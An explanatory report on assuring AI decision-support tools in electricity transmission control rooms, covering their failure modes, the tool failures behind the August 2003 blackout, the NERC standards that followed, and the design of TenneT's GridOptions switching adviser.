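# Assurance of AI decision-support tools in transmission grid control rooms

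## What grid control rooms do and where AI advice enters

A transmission grid is the high-voltage network that carries electricity from power stations, wind farms and solar parks to the local networks that supply homes and factories. A transmission system operator (TSO) runs the grid in real time. North American operators have other names, such as independent system operator, but do the same job and also count as TSOs. One of them, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), handles about 1,250 generating units and serves more than 27 million customers, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025).

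Control room staff watch the transmission grid around the clock and step in when a line, a transformer or a voltage gets too close to its limit. They have had software to help them for decades. Some transmission system operators (TSOs) are now adding AI tools that forecast, sort alarms or recommend what to do. The engineering question is what happens to the grid when such a tool fails, and answering it requires knowing what the staff do without AI.

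### The control-room cycle

Operators do most of their work through the energy management system (EMS), the software that collects measurements, raises alarms, estimates the grid's state and sends commands. Instruments in the substations report flows, voltages and switch positions every few seconds, but some readings are noisy and some are missing. A program in the EMS, the state estimator, therefore calculates the set of voltages and flows that best fits all the readings together, usually by minimising the weighted sum of squared differences between the meter readings and the values that a model of the grid implies. This works because the grid has more meters than are needed to determine its state. Suppose two lines feed a town, and the meters show 60 megawatts (MW) on each line and 120 MW arriving, so the readings agree. If one line meter jumps to 80 MW while the total stays at 120 MW,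 the mismatch is grounds for rejecting that meter's reading.

Contingency analysis then tests whether the grid meets the N-1 criterion, the rule that it must stay within limits after the loss of any single element. Starting from the estimated state, the program removes one line, transformer or generator from the model, recalculates the flows and records any limit that the remaining equipment would exceed. It restores that element before removing the next.

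The N-1 criterion can require an operator to act even when every line is within its limits. Suppose a town is supplied by only two parallel lines, each rated at 100 MW and carrying 60 MW. If one line fails, all 120 MW moves to the other, which is then overloaded by 20 MW. It heats up and sags, and if the protection equipment disconnects it, the town loses its supply. (Real lines often have a higher rating for short periods, which this example leaves out.) To satisfy the criterion, the operator has to reduce the transfer to 100 MW while both lines are still working. In general, *n* identical parallel lines of rating *R* can securely carry (*n* − 1) × *R*.

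To reduce the flow from 120 to 100 MW, the operator chooses a remedial action, a step that relieves an overload or a voltage problem. The obvious choice here is to turn generation down by 20 MW at the sending end and up by 20 MW near the town. In a larger grid the operator might instead reconnect the lines inside a substation so that some of the power takes another route. The operator then sends the command or phones the power station, the measurements change, and the cycle starts again.

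Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues (2022), in *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations*, describe the operator's work as four steps: perceiving the situation, working out what it means, exploring possible actions and carrying one out. They say that conventional control-room software mostly treats the grid one snapshot at a time, whereas operators make decisions in sequence. A switching action at noon, for example, changes which actions are available at three. They base their case for AI largely on this limitation of conventional software.

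### Where AI enters

A working group at CIGRE, the international association of power-system engineers, identified five uses for AI along an operator's workflow: renewable forecasting, security assessment, alarm management, visual inspection and congestion management (keeping flows within limits). The survey behind CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* reached 109 people in 26 countries, 58 of them at system operators, but it dates from late 2022 and early 2023. Information on what is in service now has to come from newer and more scattered sources.

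Forecasting is the most established use of AI in control rooms. ERCOT has two machine-learning forecasting tools in service, one for the charge held in the grid's batteries and one for the consumption of large flexible loads, which are big sites that can change their demand at short notice. Both update every hour and forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. An ensemble averages several models, and a separate neural network supplies an additional forecast for some extreme weather. The tools do not recommend actions such as opening a switch, but a bad forecast can mislead an operator about how tight supply will be in the evening.

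Alarm triage is closer to the operator's decisions. One disturbance can set off a flood of alarms, and somebody has to find the few that matter. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) has built an assistant for this, aLLarMa, which has a public demonstration site. According to EPRI (2026), an operator types a question in plain English and gets back a table, a diagram and an explanation from a language model, and the latest version also suggests basic actions. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents a similar alarm tool, SEA-IT, which runs its model on site.

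Screening means running many what-if cases quickly and passing the worrying ones on for closer study. ERCOT's calculation for finding a generator dispatch that meets the N-1 criterion is so slow that staff have to limit the studies they run in real time. In August 2025, ERCOT listed machine learning only as a possible way to speed this up. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools for grid operation through its Genesis Mission, where learned models for fast screening are at the research stage.

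Fewer tools recommend actions on the grid itself. In 2022 Viebahn and colleagues described one leading technique for this as a research niche without substantial deployment. TenneT, the Dutch TSO where two of them worked, has since deployed GridOptions, which recommends such actions to its operators. At Swissgrid, the Swiss TSO, AI automatically activates control energy (the reserve power that keeps supply and demand in balance) while the operator keeps an overview.

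Text assistants built on language models are the newest group, and nearly all are still being tested. One is eGridGPT, which NLR, a US national laboratory, describes in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) as a combination of language models, simulation and visual displays. PNNL, another national laboratory, is working with Amazon to test AI aids for operators in PNNL's replica of a control room. ERCOT lists real-time operator support from language models only as a potential use.

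Some of the AI that TSOs announce is used further from real-time grid operation than the announcements suggest. Industrial News' *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* opens by saying that AI has "breached the control room doors", but the project is a pilot that starts with outage management, the handling of requests to take equipment out of service. CAISO's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* warns that inaccurate or incomplete data in such a request can cause trouble in real time, but handling these requests is very different from telling an operator how to relieve an overloaded line. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern United States, already uses an AI tool to review applications from new power plants. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, its chief strategy officer,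 Khan (2026), rules out autonomous operation and writes that "the discretion of the operator is more important than ever".

The machine-learning tools in daily service mostly produce forecasts or process applications. Those that interpret alarms or propose operating steps are mostly demonstrations, with TenneT and Swissgrid as exceptions. This picture is based on what TSOs and laboratories choose to publish, so it would miss a tool that a utility uses without publicizing it.

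### Learned models, search and optimisation

The label "AI" covers very different software. ERCOT treats AI as the umbrella term and machine learning as the part in which a program learns from data. Viebahn and colleagues also count brute-force search and hand-written expert rules as AI. Under definitions this wide, a vendor can truthfully sell a conventional optimiser as AI. Idaho National Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems* therefore sorts grid software into four categories: traditional (no evidence of AI), emerging (AI planned or in development), hybrid (AI through an external application) and native (AI built into the core).

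In a trial at TenneT, Viebahn and colleagues tested whether switching alone could remove the large overloads that new solar parks would cause in part of the 110 kilovolt grid in the north of the Netherlands. They allowed changes at only seven substations, which gives about 200 valid configurations with one substation changed, about 15,000 with two and about 600,000 with three. At one second per power-flow calculation, checking all the three-substation configurations would take about a week, but the operator needs an answer in minutes.

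They tried two ways around this. The first was a simple search that calculated the effect of every possible change to a single substation at each time step and chose the best, without considering later steps. It reduced the overloads but did not clear them. The second used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards for good results and gradually learns a policy that earns the most reward. The trained agent cleared all the overloads, changing two substations in some solutions and three in others. The comparison covers one day of a near-future scenario in a small part of one grid, so it is a proof of concept and gives little evidence of how often the agent would fail elsewhere.

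The two kinds of software tend to fail in different ways, which matters for assurance. A search that runs a power-flow calculation on every candidate has checked its recommendation against physics, provided its inputs are right. Its weakness is typically time, since it may not finish, though an optimiser may also find no solution. A learned model answers almost at once, and usually does so even when the grid looks nothing like its training data. The data itself is also a problem. ERCOT acknowledges that much of what its applications accumulate is incomplete, inconsistent and hard to access, and that models need continuous retuning because the grid keeps changing. Many tools combine both methods, so it is useful to ask of any product which parts of its answer are learned and which are calculated.

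### Four failures

A decision-support tool is software that recommends or ranks actions for an operator. In the earlier example of two lines carrying 60 MW each, the tool should recommend cutting the transfer by 20 MW.

The tool may give no answer because a server has crashed or a solver has found no solution. The operator can still read the contingency analysis and make the cut unaided. The harm depends mostly on whether anyone notices the failure. Operators notice a blank screen, but not one that still shows the last recommendation from an hour ago. In such a silent failure, the tool looks normal, so nobody starts the fallback (the procedure and equipment for working without it).

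A late answer can cause harm in two ways. One line may fail while the tool is still calculating, leaving the other to carry 120 MW. The transfer may also rise to 130 MW before the recommendation appears, in which case a 20 MW cut that was correct for 120 MW leaves 110 MW, which still violates the N-1 criterion.

The tool can also be wrong, for example by reporting that 120 MW is secure. Its training data may have come from a period when a third line ran alongside the other two, and three lines can securely carry 200 MW. Nothing on the screen distinguishes this from a correct result. A control room has only minutes to catch such an error, but errors of this kind can last much longer. ERCOT acknowledges that the rule-based checks in its electricity market, where most pricing anomalies came from faulty input data, could leave some problems undetected for over six months.

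Finally, an attacker may cause the wrong answer. Suppose the real flow is still 120 MW, but someone alters the readings so that each line appears to carry 45 MW and the town appears to receive 90 MW. The altered readings agree with one another, so the state estimator does not reject them. The tool then correctly calculates that a 90 MW transfer needs no action.

A wrong answer caused by an attacker looks the same on the operator's screen as an ordinary one, but the defences differ. Unlike broken meters, an attacker can coordinate false readings and time them for the worst hour of the year. A power-flow check is a physics calculation, separate from the AI, that tests a recommendation before an operator acts on it. It would catch the error from the tool that had learned from a three-line grid, as long as the check used the current two-line model. It gives no protection against the attacker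 if it uses the same false readings as the AI.

### What assurance has to establish

Assurance for such a tool is evidence that each of the four failures is prevented, detected or survivable. If the answer is late, for example, a faster computer helps prevent the failure, a time stamp on every recommendation lets the operator detect it, and a standing rule to hold the transfer at 100 MW whenever valid advice is missing makes it survivable. Somebody has to test these measures by delaying the tool on purpose and watching what the control room does, because a description of them is not enough evidence.

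Many published claims have little evidence behind them by that standard. EPRI states that guardrails in aLLarMa "eliminate hallucinations", the confident errors that language models make, but its slides include no test of this. EPRI has also started an initiative, SAFERai.power, that could produce better evidence. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* lists three planned outputs: a framework of failure modes and autonomy levels, templates in which suppliers and utilities document risks, and an open-source assessment toolkit. More than 25 organisations have joined, including PJM and the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids.

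An assurance case depends mostly on robustness, fault tolerance and cybersecurity, which people often confuse. Robustness is how well a tool keeps working when its inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or manipulated. For example, a robust tool still recommends the same 20 MW cut when a meter reads 63 instead of 60. Fault tolerance is the ability of the tool, or of the control room around it, to keep functioning when a component fails. It resembles the N-1 criterion, but applies to software instead of lines. Cybersecurity is the protection of the tool, its data and its connections against deliberate interference. It overlaps with robustness when an attacker manipulates the inputs, but it also covers stolen passwords and altered software.

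A tool can have one of these properties and lack the others. For example, two servers running the same badly trained model will keep the tool running if one server fails, but both will give the same wrong answers.

Many TSOs and researchers also rely on a fourth safeguard, the advisory-only design, in which the tool cannot send commands to the grid and a human decides on every action. Viebahn and colleagues describe a tool that offers a set of possible actions and an operator who judges which are acceptable. This design protects against a harmful recommendation if the operator has the time and information to recognise it. It is weaker against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. It protects least when the tool wrongly reports that no action is needed. In the two-line example, the tool reports that 120 MW is safe, so the operator has no proposed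 command to refuse, and the transfer stays where it is until a line fails.

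## The August 2003 blackout and tools that failed without warning

Shortly after 4 p.m. on 14 August 2003, a blackout spread across parts of eight US states and Ontario, an area of about 50 million people. It cut off 61,800 MW of demand, and some parts of the United States did not get power back for two days, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). The failures of an alarm program and a state estimator contributed to the blackout. Both tools were conventional software that could not open a switch or adjust a generator's output. They only informed people, as an AI tool does in an advisory-only design.

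The times and figures below come mostly from the task force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*.

### FirstEnergy's alarms

FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron, received its last valid alarm at 14:14. Its alarm program then stopped processing events. The rest of the energy management system kept collecting good measurements and passing them on to neighbouring control rooms, so an operator who paged through the displays by hand could still have followed the state of the grid. FirstEnergy's operators had no reason to do that, because operators who rely on alarms take a lack of them to mean that nothing has changed.

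Several remote terminals in substations failed between 14:20 and 14:25, and the EMS automatically paged the IT staff. At 14:41 the server that ran the alarm program failed too. The EMS moved everything on it to a standby server, which failed at 14:54. The IT staff received a page each time and set to work, but did not tell the operators. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds to do so. The strip charts in the control room kept scrolling while their pens drew the last recorded value as a flat line.

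At 15:08 the IT staff finished restarting the first server. Its diagnostics showed every expected process running, so they thought they had solved the problem. They did not check with the control room, where the alarms were still frozen.

People elsewhere on the grid could see more than the operators. American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility that owned the other end of the Star-South Canton line, phoned at 14:32 about a brief disconnection five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy had no alarm for it and did not pursue the matter. AEP phoned again at 15:19, with the same result. From 15:35, two power stations and FirstEnergy's own control centre in Pennsylvania reported voltage spikes and other signs of a disturbance. One operator decided it must be "somebody else's problem" because his screens showed nothing.

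This is automation bias without any recommendation to accept. The operators had several independent reports from people and an empty alarm list, and they trusted the list. They did so even though alarms had failed before, often enough that one operator told investigators he was not surprised. The task force found no evidence that anyone in the control room recognised the EMS fault until 15:42, when an operator told the IT staff that they had "something seriously sick". That was 88 minutes after the last alarm. (One operator's log mentions the loss of alarms at 14:14, but he may have written the entry later.)

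In the meantime FirstEnergy lost three 345 kilovolt lines. Each one touched a tree and tripped, meaning that its protection equipment disconnected it.

| Line | Tripped at | Flow, as share of emergency rating | When FirstEnergy's operators knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harding-Chamberlin | 15:05:41 | 44% | After 15:36 by the company's account; investigators found no evidence of it before the blackout |
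| Hanna-Juniper | 15:32:03 | 88% | By 15:56, when they mentioned it to PJM |
| Star-South Canton | 15:41:35 | 93% | 15:45, from AEP's phone call |

### MISO's state estimator

A reliability coordinator monitors the grids of several utilities and can warn them of trouble. FirstEnergy's coordinator was the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO). MISO's state estimator normally ran every five minutes and supplied the starting point for its contingency analysis.

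At about 12:15 the estimator produced a solution that disagreed too much with the measurements. A 230 kilovolt line was out of service, but MISO's model still had it in service because nobody had yet set up the automatic link for its status. An analyst corrected the status by hand and had good results from both programs by 13:07. He had switched off the five-minute trigger while troubleshooting and forgot to switch it back on before he went to lunch.

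Someone noticed at about 14:40 and restored the trigger, but now the estimator found no solution. Another line without an automatic link, Stuart-Atlanta, had tripped at 14:02, and the model still showed it in service. The two-line example shows why this kept the estimator from solving. Suppose one of the two lines has tripped, so that the meters read 0 and 120 MW on the lines and 120 MW arriving in the town. A model with two identical lines in service has to split the flow equally, so its best fit is 60 MW on each line, which is off by 60 MW on both. No set of voltages removes the mismatch, because the error is in the model and not in a meter.

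At 15:09 an engineer told the MISO operator that Stuart-Atlanta seemed to be the problem. The operator replied, wrongly, that the line was in service, and the engineer spent another 20 minutes trying to get a solution on that assumption. Then the operator phoned PJM, the line's coordinator, and learned that the line was out. The contingency analysis solved at 15:41. Both programs were running automatically again at 16:04, nearly four hours after the first bad solution and two minutes before the blackout began to cascade. The task force calculated that losing Stuart-Atlanta had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid, so the loss mattered only because the line's missing status stopped MISO's software from working.

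MISO also had a tool that monitored key groups of lines. It kept producing results, but they were wrong after the Harding-Chamberlin line tripped at 15:05, because the tool's model still included that line. The tool therefore predicted that losing the Hanna-Juniper line would cause no overload. MISO had received the signals from Harding-Chamberlin's circuit breakers, but its software did not link them to a line, and staff discovered the trip only when they went through the breaker log that evening.

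According to a sidebar in the final report, MISO's contingency analysis showed several hundred violations at around 15:00, some of them on FirstEnergy's grid, which is hard to reconcile with the account that the tool was out of service at the time. If the sidebar is right, MISO's staff had a long list of warnings, but they had good reason to distrust the program that produced it, so the list was little more useful to them than no list.

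### The software fault and the standby server

Finding the fault in FirstEnergy's alarm program took about eight weeks. The Register (2004) reports that the team went through roughly a million lines of code at GE Energy, which had supplied the EMS. They reproduced the crash only after adding delays to the program while feeding it alarms.

The fault was a race condition, an error that appears only when two processes run in an unlucky order. According to ISN's *Tracking the Blackout bug*, a coding mistake allowed two processes to write to the same data structure at once. The corrupted data sent the alarm program into an infinite loop. In a simplified example, the structure is a list in which each alarm stores the address of the next. If two processes insert alarms at the same place and moment, the first alarm can end up pointing to the second and the second back to the first. A program trying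 to reach the end of the list would then loop forever. The real error had a window of only milliseconds, which helps explain how it could escape ordinary testing.

FirstEnergy had a standby server in case a computer broke. But the EMS moved the alarm program to the standby in its stalled state, and the standby failed 13 minutes later. Restarting a single server did not help either. Early on 15 August, the staff fixed the problem with a cold reboot, shutting down and restarting every computer in the EMS. They had discussed doing this with the operators after 15:42 the previous afternoon, but the operators decided against it because the grid was already in a precarious state and they would have had even less information during the restart.

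Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables both a component and its backup. Suppose each of two servers is down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time. If one failure in ten has a cause that affects both servers, both are down about 0.11% of the time, eleven times as often (0.1 × 1% for shared causes, plus (0.9 × 1%)² for independent failures that overlap). A third identical server would hardly lower this figure, because the shared causes would disable it too.

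### What working tools could have changed

Until 15:05 the grid met the N-1 criterion. In the task force's simulations, it could withstand any one of more than 800 contingencies. After the Harding-Chamberlin line tripped, the loss of the Hanna-Juniper line would have pushed another line beyond its emergency rating. Under the operating policy of the time, FirstEnergy had 30 minutes to make the grid secure again, but Hanna-Juniper tripped after 26 minutes.

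Even an operator with perfect information would have had few good options. One was to cut scheduled power trades between regions, which AEP asked PJM to do at 15:35. Such cuts usually take 30 to 60 minutes to have an effect, and the task force calculated that the 350 MW cut AEP requested would have done little to relieve the overloaded line. Load shedding, which means deliberately disconnecting customers, could have worked. Shedding 500 MW around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 might not have saved the Star-South Canton line, which was about to touch a tree again, but in the simulations it prevented the later loss of the Sammis-Star line, whose trip at 16:05:57 started the cascade.

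As more lines failed, the amount of demand that had to be disconnected grew. It reached 1,500 MW just before the Sammis-Star line tripped, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's total demand an hour earlier. Silverstein, one of the investigators, told the Los Angeles Times (*Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*) that disconnecting this much would have kept the event "a local Ohio problem".

FirstEnergy probably would not have shed load in time even with working alarms. Its operators could disconnect few customers remotely, and its plan relied on calling staff out to operate switches. It had no automatic load shedding for such a case, and it had never trained its operators on a simulator. The best evidence is that nobody shed load or declared an emergency between about 15:45, when the shift supervisor told his manager that it looked as if they were losing the system, and 16:05:57.

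FirstEnergy had also neglected a contingency analysis tool that it could have used. The tool's automatic mode had given trouble since 1995, so the staff ran it by hand, and only when they had doubts about the grid. They did not run it when they lost Eastlake 5, a 597 MW generating unit, at 13:31, although the alarms were still working then. The task force's simulations showed that with Eastlake 5 in service, there would have been no overloads beyond emergency ratings even after the Harding-Chamberlin line tripped.

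The remaining causes had little to do with software. FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its lines and had not properly studied how low its voltages could safely go. Neighbours with working tools did not prevent the blackout either. AEP's contingency analysis covered too few of FirstEnergy's lines to predict the overload on Star-South Canton. When PJM phoned at 15:56 to report an emergency overload on Sammis-Star, FirstEnergy could not confirm it, perhaps because it used a limit of 1,310 megavolt-amperes for that line while PJM used 1,076.

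The tool failures explain why nobody acted between 15:05 and 15:45 better than they explain the blackout as a whole. Because of them, FirstEnergy missed the period when disconnecting a small amount of load would probably have been enough to prevent the blackout, but the company might not have used that time well even with working tools.

### The rules that followed

In 2003, compliance with North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) policies was voluntary, and they had no detailed requirements for monitoring and testing an EMS. The first response was an order to FirstEnergy alone, quoted in ADTmag's *Dont shoot the developer* (2004), to install all the fixes its EMS needed until it had replaced the system. NERC's technical analysis, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, identified the more general problem that FirstEnergy had no means of detecting an alarm failure and ran no periodic diagnostics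 on the alarm processor.

NERC's standards are now mandatory, and *TOP-010-1(i)* closes that gap by requiring every transmission operator to have an alarm process monitor, which notifies control-room staff when the alarm processor has failed. *IRO-018-1(i)* imposes the same duty on reliability coordinators. The federal energy regulator issued its order on the original versions of both standards on 22 September 2016, thirteen years after the blackout, according to a letter NERC sent the regulator that November.

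NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives "heartbeat" and "watchdog" programs as examples of such a monitor, and allows it to be part of the monitoring system or separate from it. The choice would have mattered at FirstEnergy, where a monitor on the same two servers could have given a warning at 14:14 but would have stopped with them at 14:54.

The same standard covers the quality of data and calculations. NERC's draft *TOP-010-1* (2015) lists the measurements a TSO must treat as potentially bad: values outside a set range, values that have not changed within a set time, values entered by hand, and anything else marked as suspect. For calculations such as contingency analysis, the TSO must define quality criteria, which may include the mismatch with measurements, and show operators the quality of the results. Such a display would have warned MISO's operators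 at 12:15, but it would not have warned them about the tool that still included the Harding-Chamberlin line.

Another standard, TOP-001, requires a TSO to ensure that someone assesses the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. FirstEnergy did no such assessment all afternoon, so the rule would have helped, but it would not have fully solved the problem. With assessments at 15:00 and 15:30, operators would have had two minutes between the first warning and the loss of Hanna-Juniper.

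EOP-008-2, one of several emergency standards for which NERC (2017) sought approval, covers the loss of a whole control centre. It requires backup functions that do not depend on the primary ones, a changeover within two hours and a yearly test. The failure of the standby server in 2003 showed why backups must be independent. However, two hours is longer than the time from FirstEnergy's last alarm to the start of the cascade.

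As worded, the rule on alarm process monitors applies only to the alarm processor. If a TSO added an AI adviser, monitoring it in the same way would be voluntary under this rule. NERC has separate cybersecurity standards and guidance on AI, and European TSOs have their own rules on the loss of tools.

### How often these tools fail now

EMS failures are routine. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) counts 88 reported events in 2018, 74 in 2019 and 58 in 2020. The median outage lasted about an hour in each year. None of these events led to the loss of a generator, a line or any customer's supply.

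The fall in reported failures probably reflects a change in reporting rather than progress. Since April 2019 the mandatory rule has covered only a complete loss of monitoring or control that lasts at least 30 minutes, and NERC suspects that companies stopped reporting partial losses. Failures of the state estimator or the contingency analysis made up 103 of the 220 events. Compared with 2018, they fell by 25% in 2019 and by 60% in 2020, from about 48 events to 36 and then 19. The other failures numbered about 40, 38 and 39 in those three years, so there was no decline outside the category that companies may have stopped reporting. Losses of the basic system that collects measurements and sends commands rose from 24 in 2019 to 30 in 2020.

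NERC had assigned root causes to 203 events. The most common category, with 67 events, was management and organisation, which includes poor planning of work and poor control of changes. The MISO analyst's mistake in forgetting the trigger would fit this category. In 2020, remote work and split shifts at backup control centres also slowed the response to some failures.

More recent figures are patchy. In the last quarter of 2025, the western part of the North American grid had three events in NERC's category for lost EMS functions, according to WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*.

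The 220 failures did no damage, which is good evidence that a control room can usually manage without its tools for an hour. This is weaker evidence about silent failures, because a company can only report an outage it has noticed. Most of these outages presumably also happened when the grid was in good condition, as FirstEnergy's grid was until 15:05.

### What an AI adviser needs

An AI adviser that usually reports "no action needed" has the same weakness as an alarm list, because its normal output looks like that of a frozen program. It therefore needs a heartbeat that checks its answers as well as whether it is running. At FirstEnergy's 15:08 restart, the diagnostics checked only that the processes were running, which they were. A separate computer could send the adviser a known case every minute, such as the two parallel lines carrying 120 MW, and sound an alarm unless the recommendation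 to cut 20 MW comes back within a few seconds. The alarm has to sound in the control room, since FirstEnergy's automatic pages reached only the IT staff. This test catches a tool that has frozen or slowed down, but it provides little evidence of how the tool will perform on a grid that is new to it.

Operators also need to see how old the tool's inputs are. A time stamp on the recommendation is not enough, because a tool can produce new results from an outdated model, as MISO's line monitor did. Each recommendation should show the age of its oldest important measurement, the mismatch in the state estimate and the lines that the model has out of service. An operator who hears by phone that a line has tripped can then check whether the tool has taken that into account. Once the inputs pass an age limit, the tool should remove the recommendation from the screen, because people under pressure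 will use whatever is still there.

A second server running the same AI model does not help as a backup if an unusual grid state crashes the model, because the second copy will receive the same state and crash too, even after a clean restart. A conventional contingency analysis with a list of prepared remedial actions is a better backup because it works by a different method. It would still depend on the same measurements and grid model, and MISO's problems began with those inputs, so staff need a way to correct a line's status by hand and someone they can phone to confirm it.

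If all of this fails, the operators have to work without the tool, and quickly. A written procedure should state how much load they may shed, where, and on whose authority. NERC recommends that companies include the loss of the EMS and of decision-support tools in their recovery plans and practise for it with drills. Most drills start with an announcement that the tool is down, so they don't test whether operators notice the failure, which is what went wrong in Ohio. A better drill would freeze the tool without telling the operators, have a colleague phone in a line trip that their screens do not show, and measure how long they take to stop relying on the tool.

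## TenneT's GridOptions and the separate power-flow check

Unlike the control-room tools that failed in 2003, which only described the state of the grid, TenneT's GridOptions also proposes actions. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh et al., 2025) describes it as one of the first AI-based decision-support tools deployed in a TSO's control room. GridOptions cannot operate a switch, and a conventional simulator recalculates the power flows for its proposals before an operator sees them.

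GridOptions is deployed, but its only users are eight senior operators. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis based partly on observation in TenneT's control room, still described the tool as at an early stage of development.

### Rerouting power inside a substation

Lines, transformers and generators connect at a substation's busbars, heavy conductors that each act as a single connection point. Many substations have two busbars joined by a switch called the busbar coupler. While the coupler is closed, the two busbars work as one. Opening it splits the substation in two and forces some of the power to take another route. Engineers call the grid's pattern of connections its topology.

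Suppose two solar parks producing 80 and 70 MW feed one substation, and two lines rated at 90 MW each carry the power to a town. Line 1 has half the impedance (opposition to alternating current) of line 2, so it carries twice as much power, 100 MW against 50 MW, and exceeds its rating by 10 MW. The operator could put the larger park and line 1 on one busbar and the smaller park and line 2 on the other, then open the coupler between them. The lines would then carry 80 and 70 MW, and TenneT would not have to pay a solar park to produce less.

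However, losing line 1 would now cut off the larger park. GridOptions requires at least two branches (lines or transformers) on each busbar of a split substation, so it would reject this plan.

### The written specification

Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, published the specification of the first version in December 2024.

| Item | First version |
|---|---|
| Area | Part of the Dutch 110 kV grid with nine controllable substations |
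| Time of use | The evening before the business day |
| Computing time | About an hour |
| Permitted actions | Substation switching only |
| Limits on those actions | At most three open busbar couplers; at least two branches on each busbar |
| Inputs | TenneT's operational grid models and power forecasts |
| Results shown to operators | Load flows from the simulator they already use |
| Benchmark | Strategies that operators already know |

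The tool has five objectives. Two are to keep line loading low, one with all equipment in service (the N-0 case) and the other in every N-1 case. The other three are to keep the plan simple, with few switching times during the day, few open couplers and small changes from one topology to the next. The specification also requires the contingency analysis to include the loss of a busbar, and the display to mark switches that operators cannot control remotely.

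A document like this gives an assessor requirements to test against, but this one sets none for availability, the maximum age of inputs, what the tool should do when data is missing, or security.

### From a million configurations to thirty strategies

TenneT's earlier trial with seven substations had about 600,000 valid configurations in which three substations were changed. There are 35 ways to pick three substations from seven and 84 from nine, so the number rises to about 1.4 million if the two extra substations resemble the others. The program has to examine each configuration for every time step of the day and every possible failure.

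It does this with the DC approximation, which despite its name is a simplified model of an alternating-current (AC) grid. Ignoring losses, the power on a line is

*P* = *V*₁*V*₂ sin(*θ*₁ − *θ*₂) / *X*

where *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the voltages at the two ends, *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are their phase angles (how far each voltage wave is through its cycle) and *X* is the line's reactance, the main part of its impedance. The DC approximation sets both voltages to their normal value and replaces the sine with the angle itself. In suitable units, that leaves *P* = (*θ*₁ − *θ*₂) / *X*.

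These equations are linear, so the program can solve one case and get many others by proportion. For example, if 40% of a line's flow moves to a neighbouring line when it trips, losing the line while it carries 60 MW adds 24 MW to the neighbour. According to *Network Topology Optimisation*, a survey of such tools by NESO, the system operator of Great Britain, DC results are typically within 1–2% of a full AC calculation, but the error can reach about 25%. A full AC calculation takes 18 times as long on a grid of NESO's size.

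A filter, which the developers named Tetris selection, then keeps the configurations that stay within limits for long stretches of the day. It takes the longest-lasting one first. It then repeatedly finds the time step with the fewest options so far and adds the longest-lasting configuration that works at that time.

Next, the program builds strategies, which are schedules that specify the topology for every time step of the day. It treats each configuration at each time step as a point and gives each move between points a penalty for line loading and switching effort. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route, then finds the path through the day with the lowest total penalty.

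Suppose configuration A would load the busiest line to 60%, 95% and 60% of its limit in three successive hours, while B would load it to 80%, 75% and 80%. If each percent counts as one point and a lower total is better, staying in A scores 60 + 95 + 60 = 215. Switching to B for the middle hour and back scores 60 + 75 + 60 = 195, plus a penalty for each of the two switches. With a penalty of 5 points per switch, the total is 205 and switching is better, but with a penalty of 15 it is 225 and staying in A is better. No single weighting suits every operator and every day, so the program draws many sets of weights at random and keeps the best few strategies for each set.

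That produces far more strategies than anyone could read. The program groups them by the substations they use and picks a few from each group, such as the best on each objective. Usually 20 to 30 strategies remain for the day.

Finally, each remaining strategy goes through a full AC power flow and contingency analysis in PowerFactory, the commercial simulator TenneT already uses in operations. A dashboard shows the results over the day, starting with a default strategy in which all couplers stay closed.

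No part of this pipeline learns from data. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) likewise describes GridOptions as relying on fast load-flow calculations, and GridOptions' developers mention machine learning only as a way to speed it up later. The tool counts as AI under the broad definition that includes search. Because it does not learn, its record is weak evidence about the learning agents that other researchers are training for the same task. But the final AC calculation would work equally well on a learning agent's proposals, since it does not depend on how a proposal was produced.

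### What the AC calculation catches

The AC calculation mainly corrects errors from the DC stage, which leaves out reactive power. Reactive power delivers no net energy but still heats the conductor. Suppose the DC stage puts 98 MW on a line rated at 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA). If the line also carries 35 megavars of reactive power, the total is √(98² + 35²), or about 104 MVA, an overload that the DC stage cannot detect.

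The check can also expose programming mistakes. The DC stage runs in Python code that TenneT's developers maintain, on a copy of the grid model that they extract for it. If the code miscalculates a flow, the result will differ from PowerFactory's.

Only the strategies that reach the last stage get this second calculation. If the DC stage puts a good configuration at 101% of a limit when its true loading is 99%, the filter drops it and the error goes unnoticed. Operators lose a usable option, but the grid is not endangered. Wrongly reporting that no action is needed would be more dangerous. The design helps guard against this because operators look first at the simulator's results for the default strategy, where they can see an overload even if the search has found no remedy.

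In the published design, the check warns the operator but does not block a strategy. If a strategy exceeds a warning threshold, the dashboard colours the affected hours yellow or red, and the operator decides what to do.

### What it cannot catch

The DC stage and the AC calculation use the same forecast, so an error in it affects both. Koster watched an incident in which the load on one branch rose to 110% of its limit and later to 120%, although the forecast had shown no congestion. The senior operator tested two switching options in the EMS, but neither relieved the branch enough. He then isolated a section of the grid, which removed the overload but sacrificed N-1 security, and asked two producers to reduce their output. While waiting for that to take effect, he found that the cause was a plant that had declared 0 MW but was producing 70 MW.

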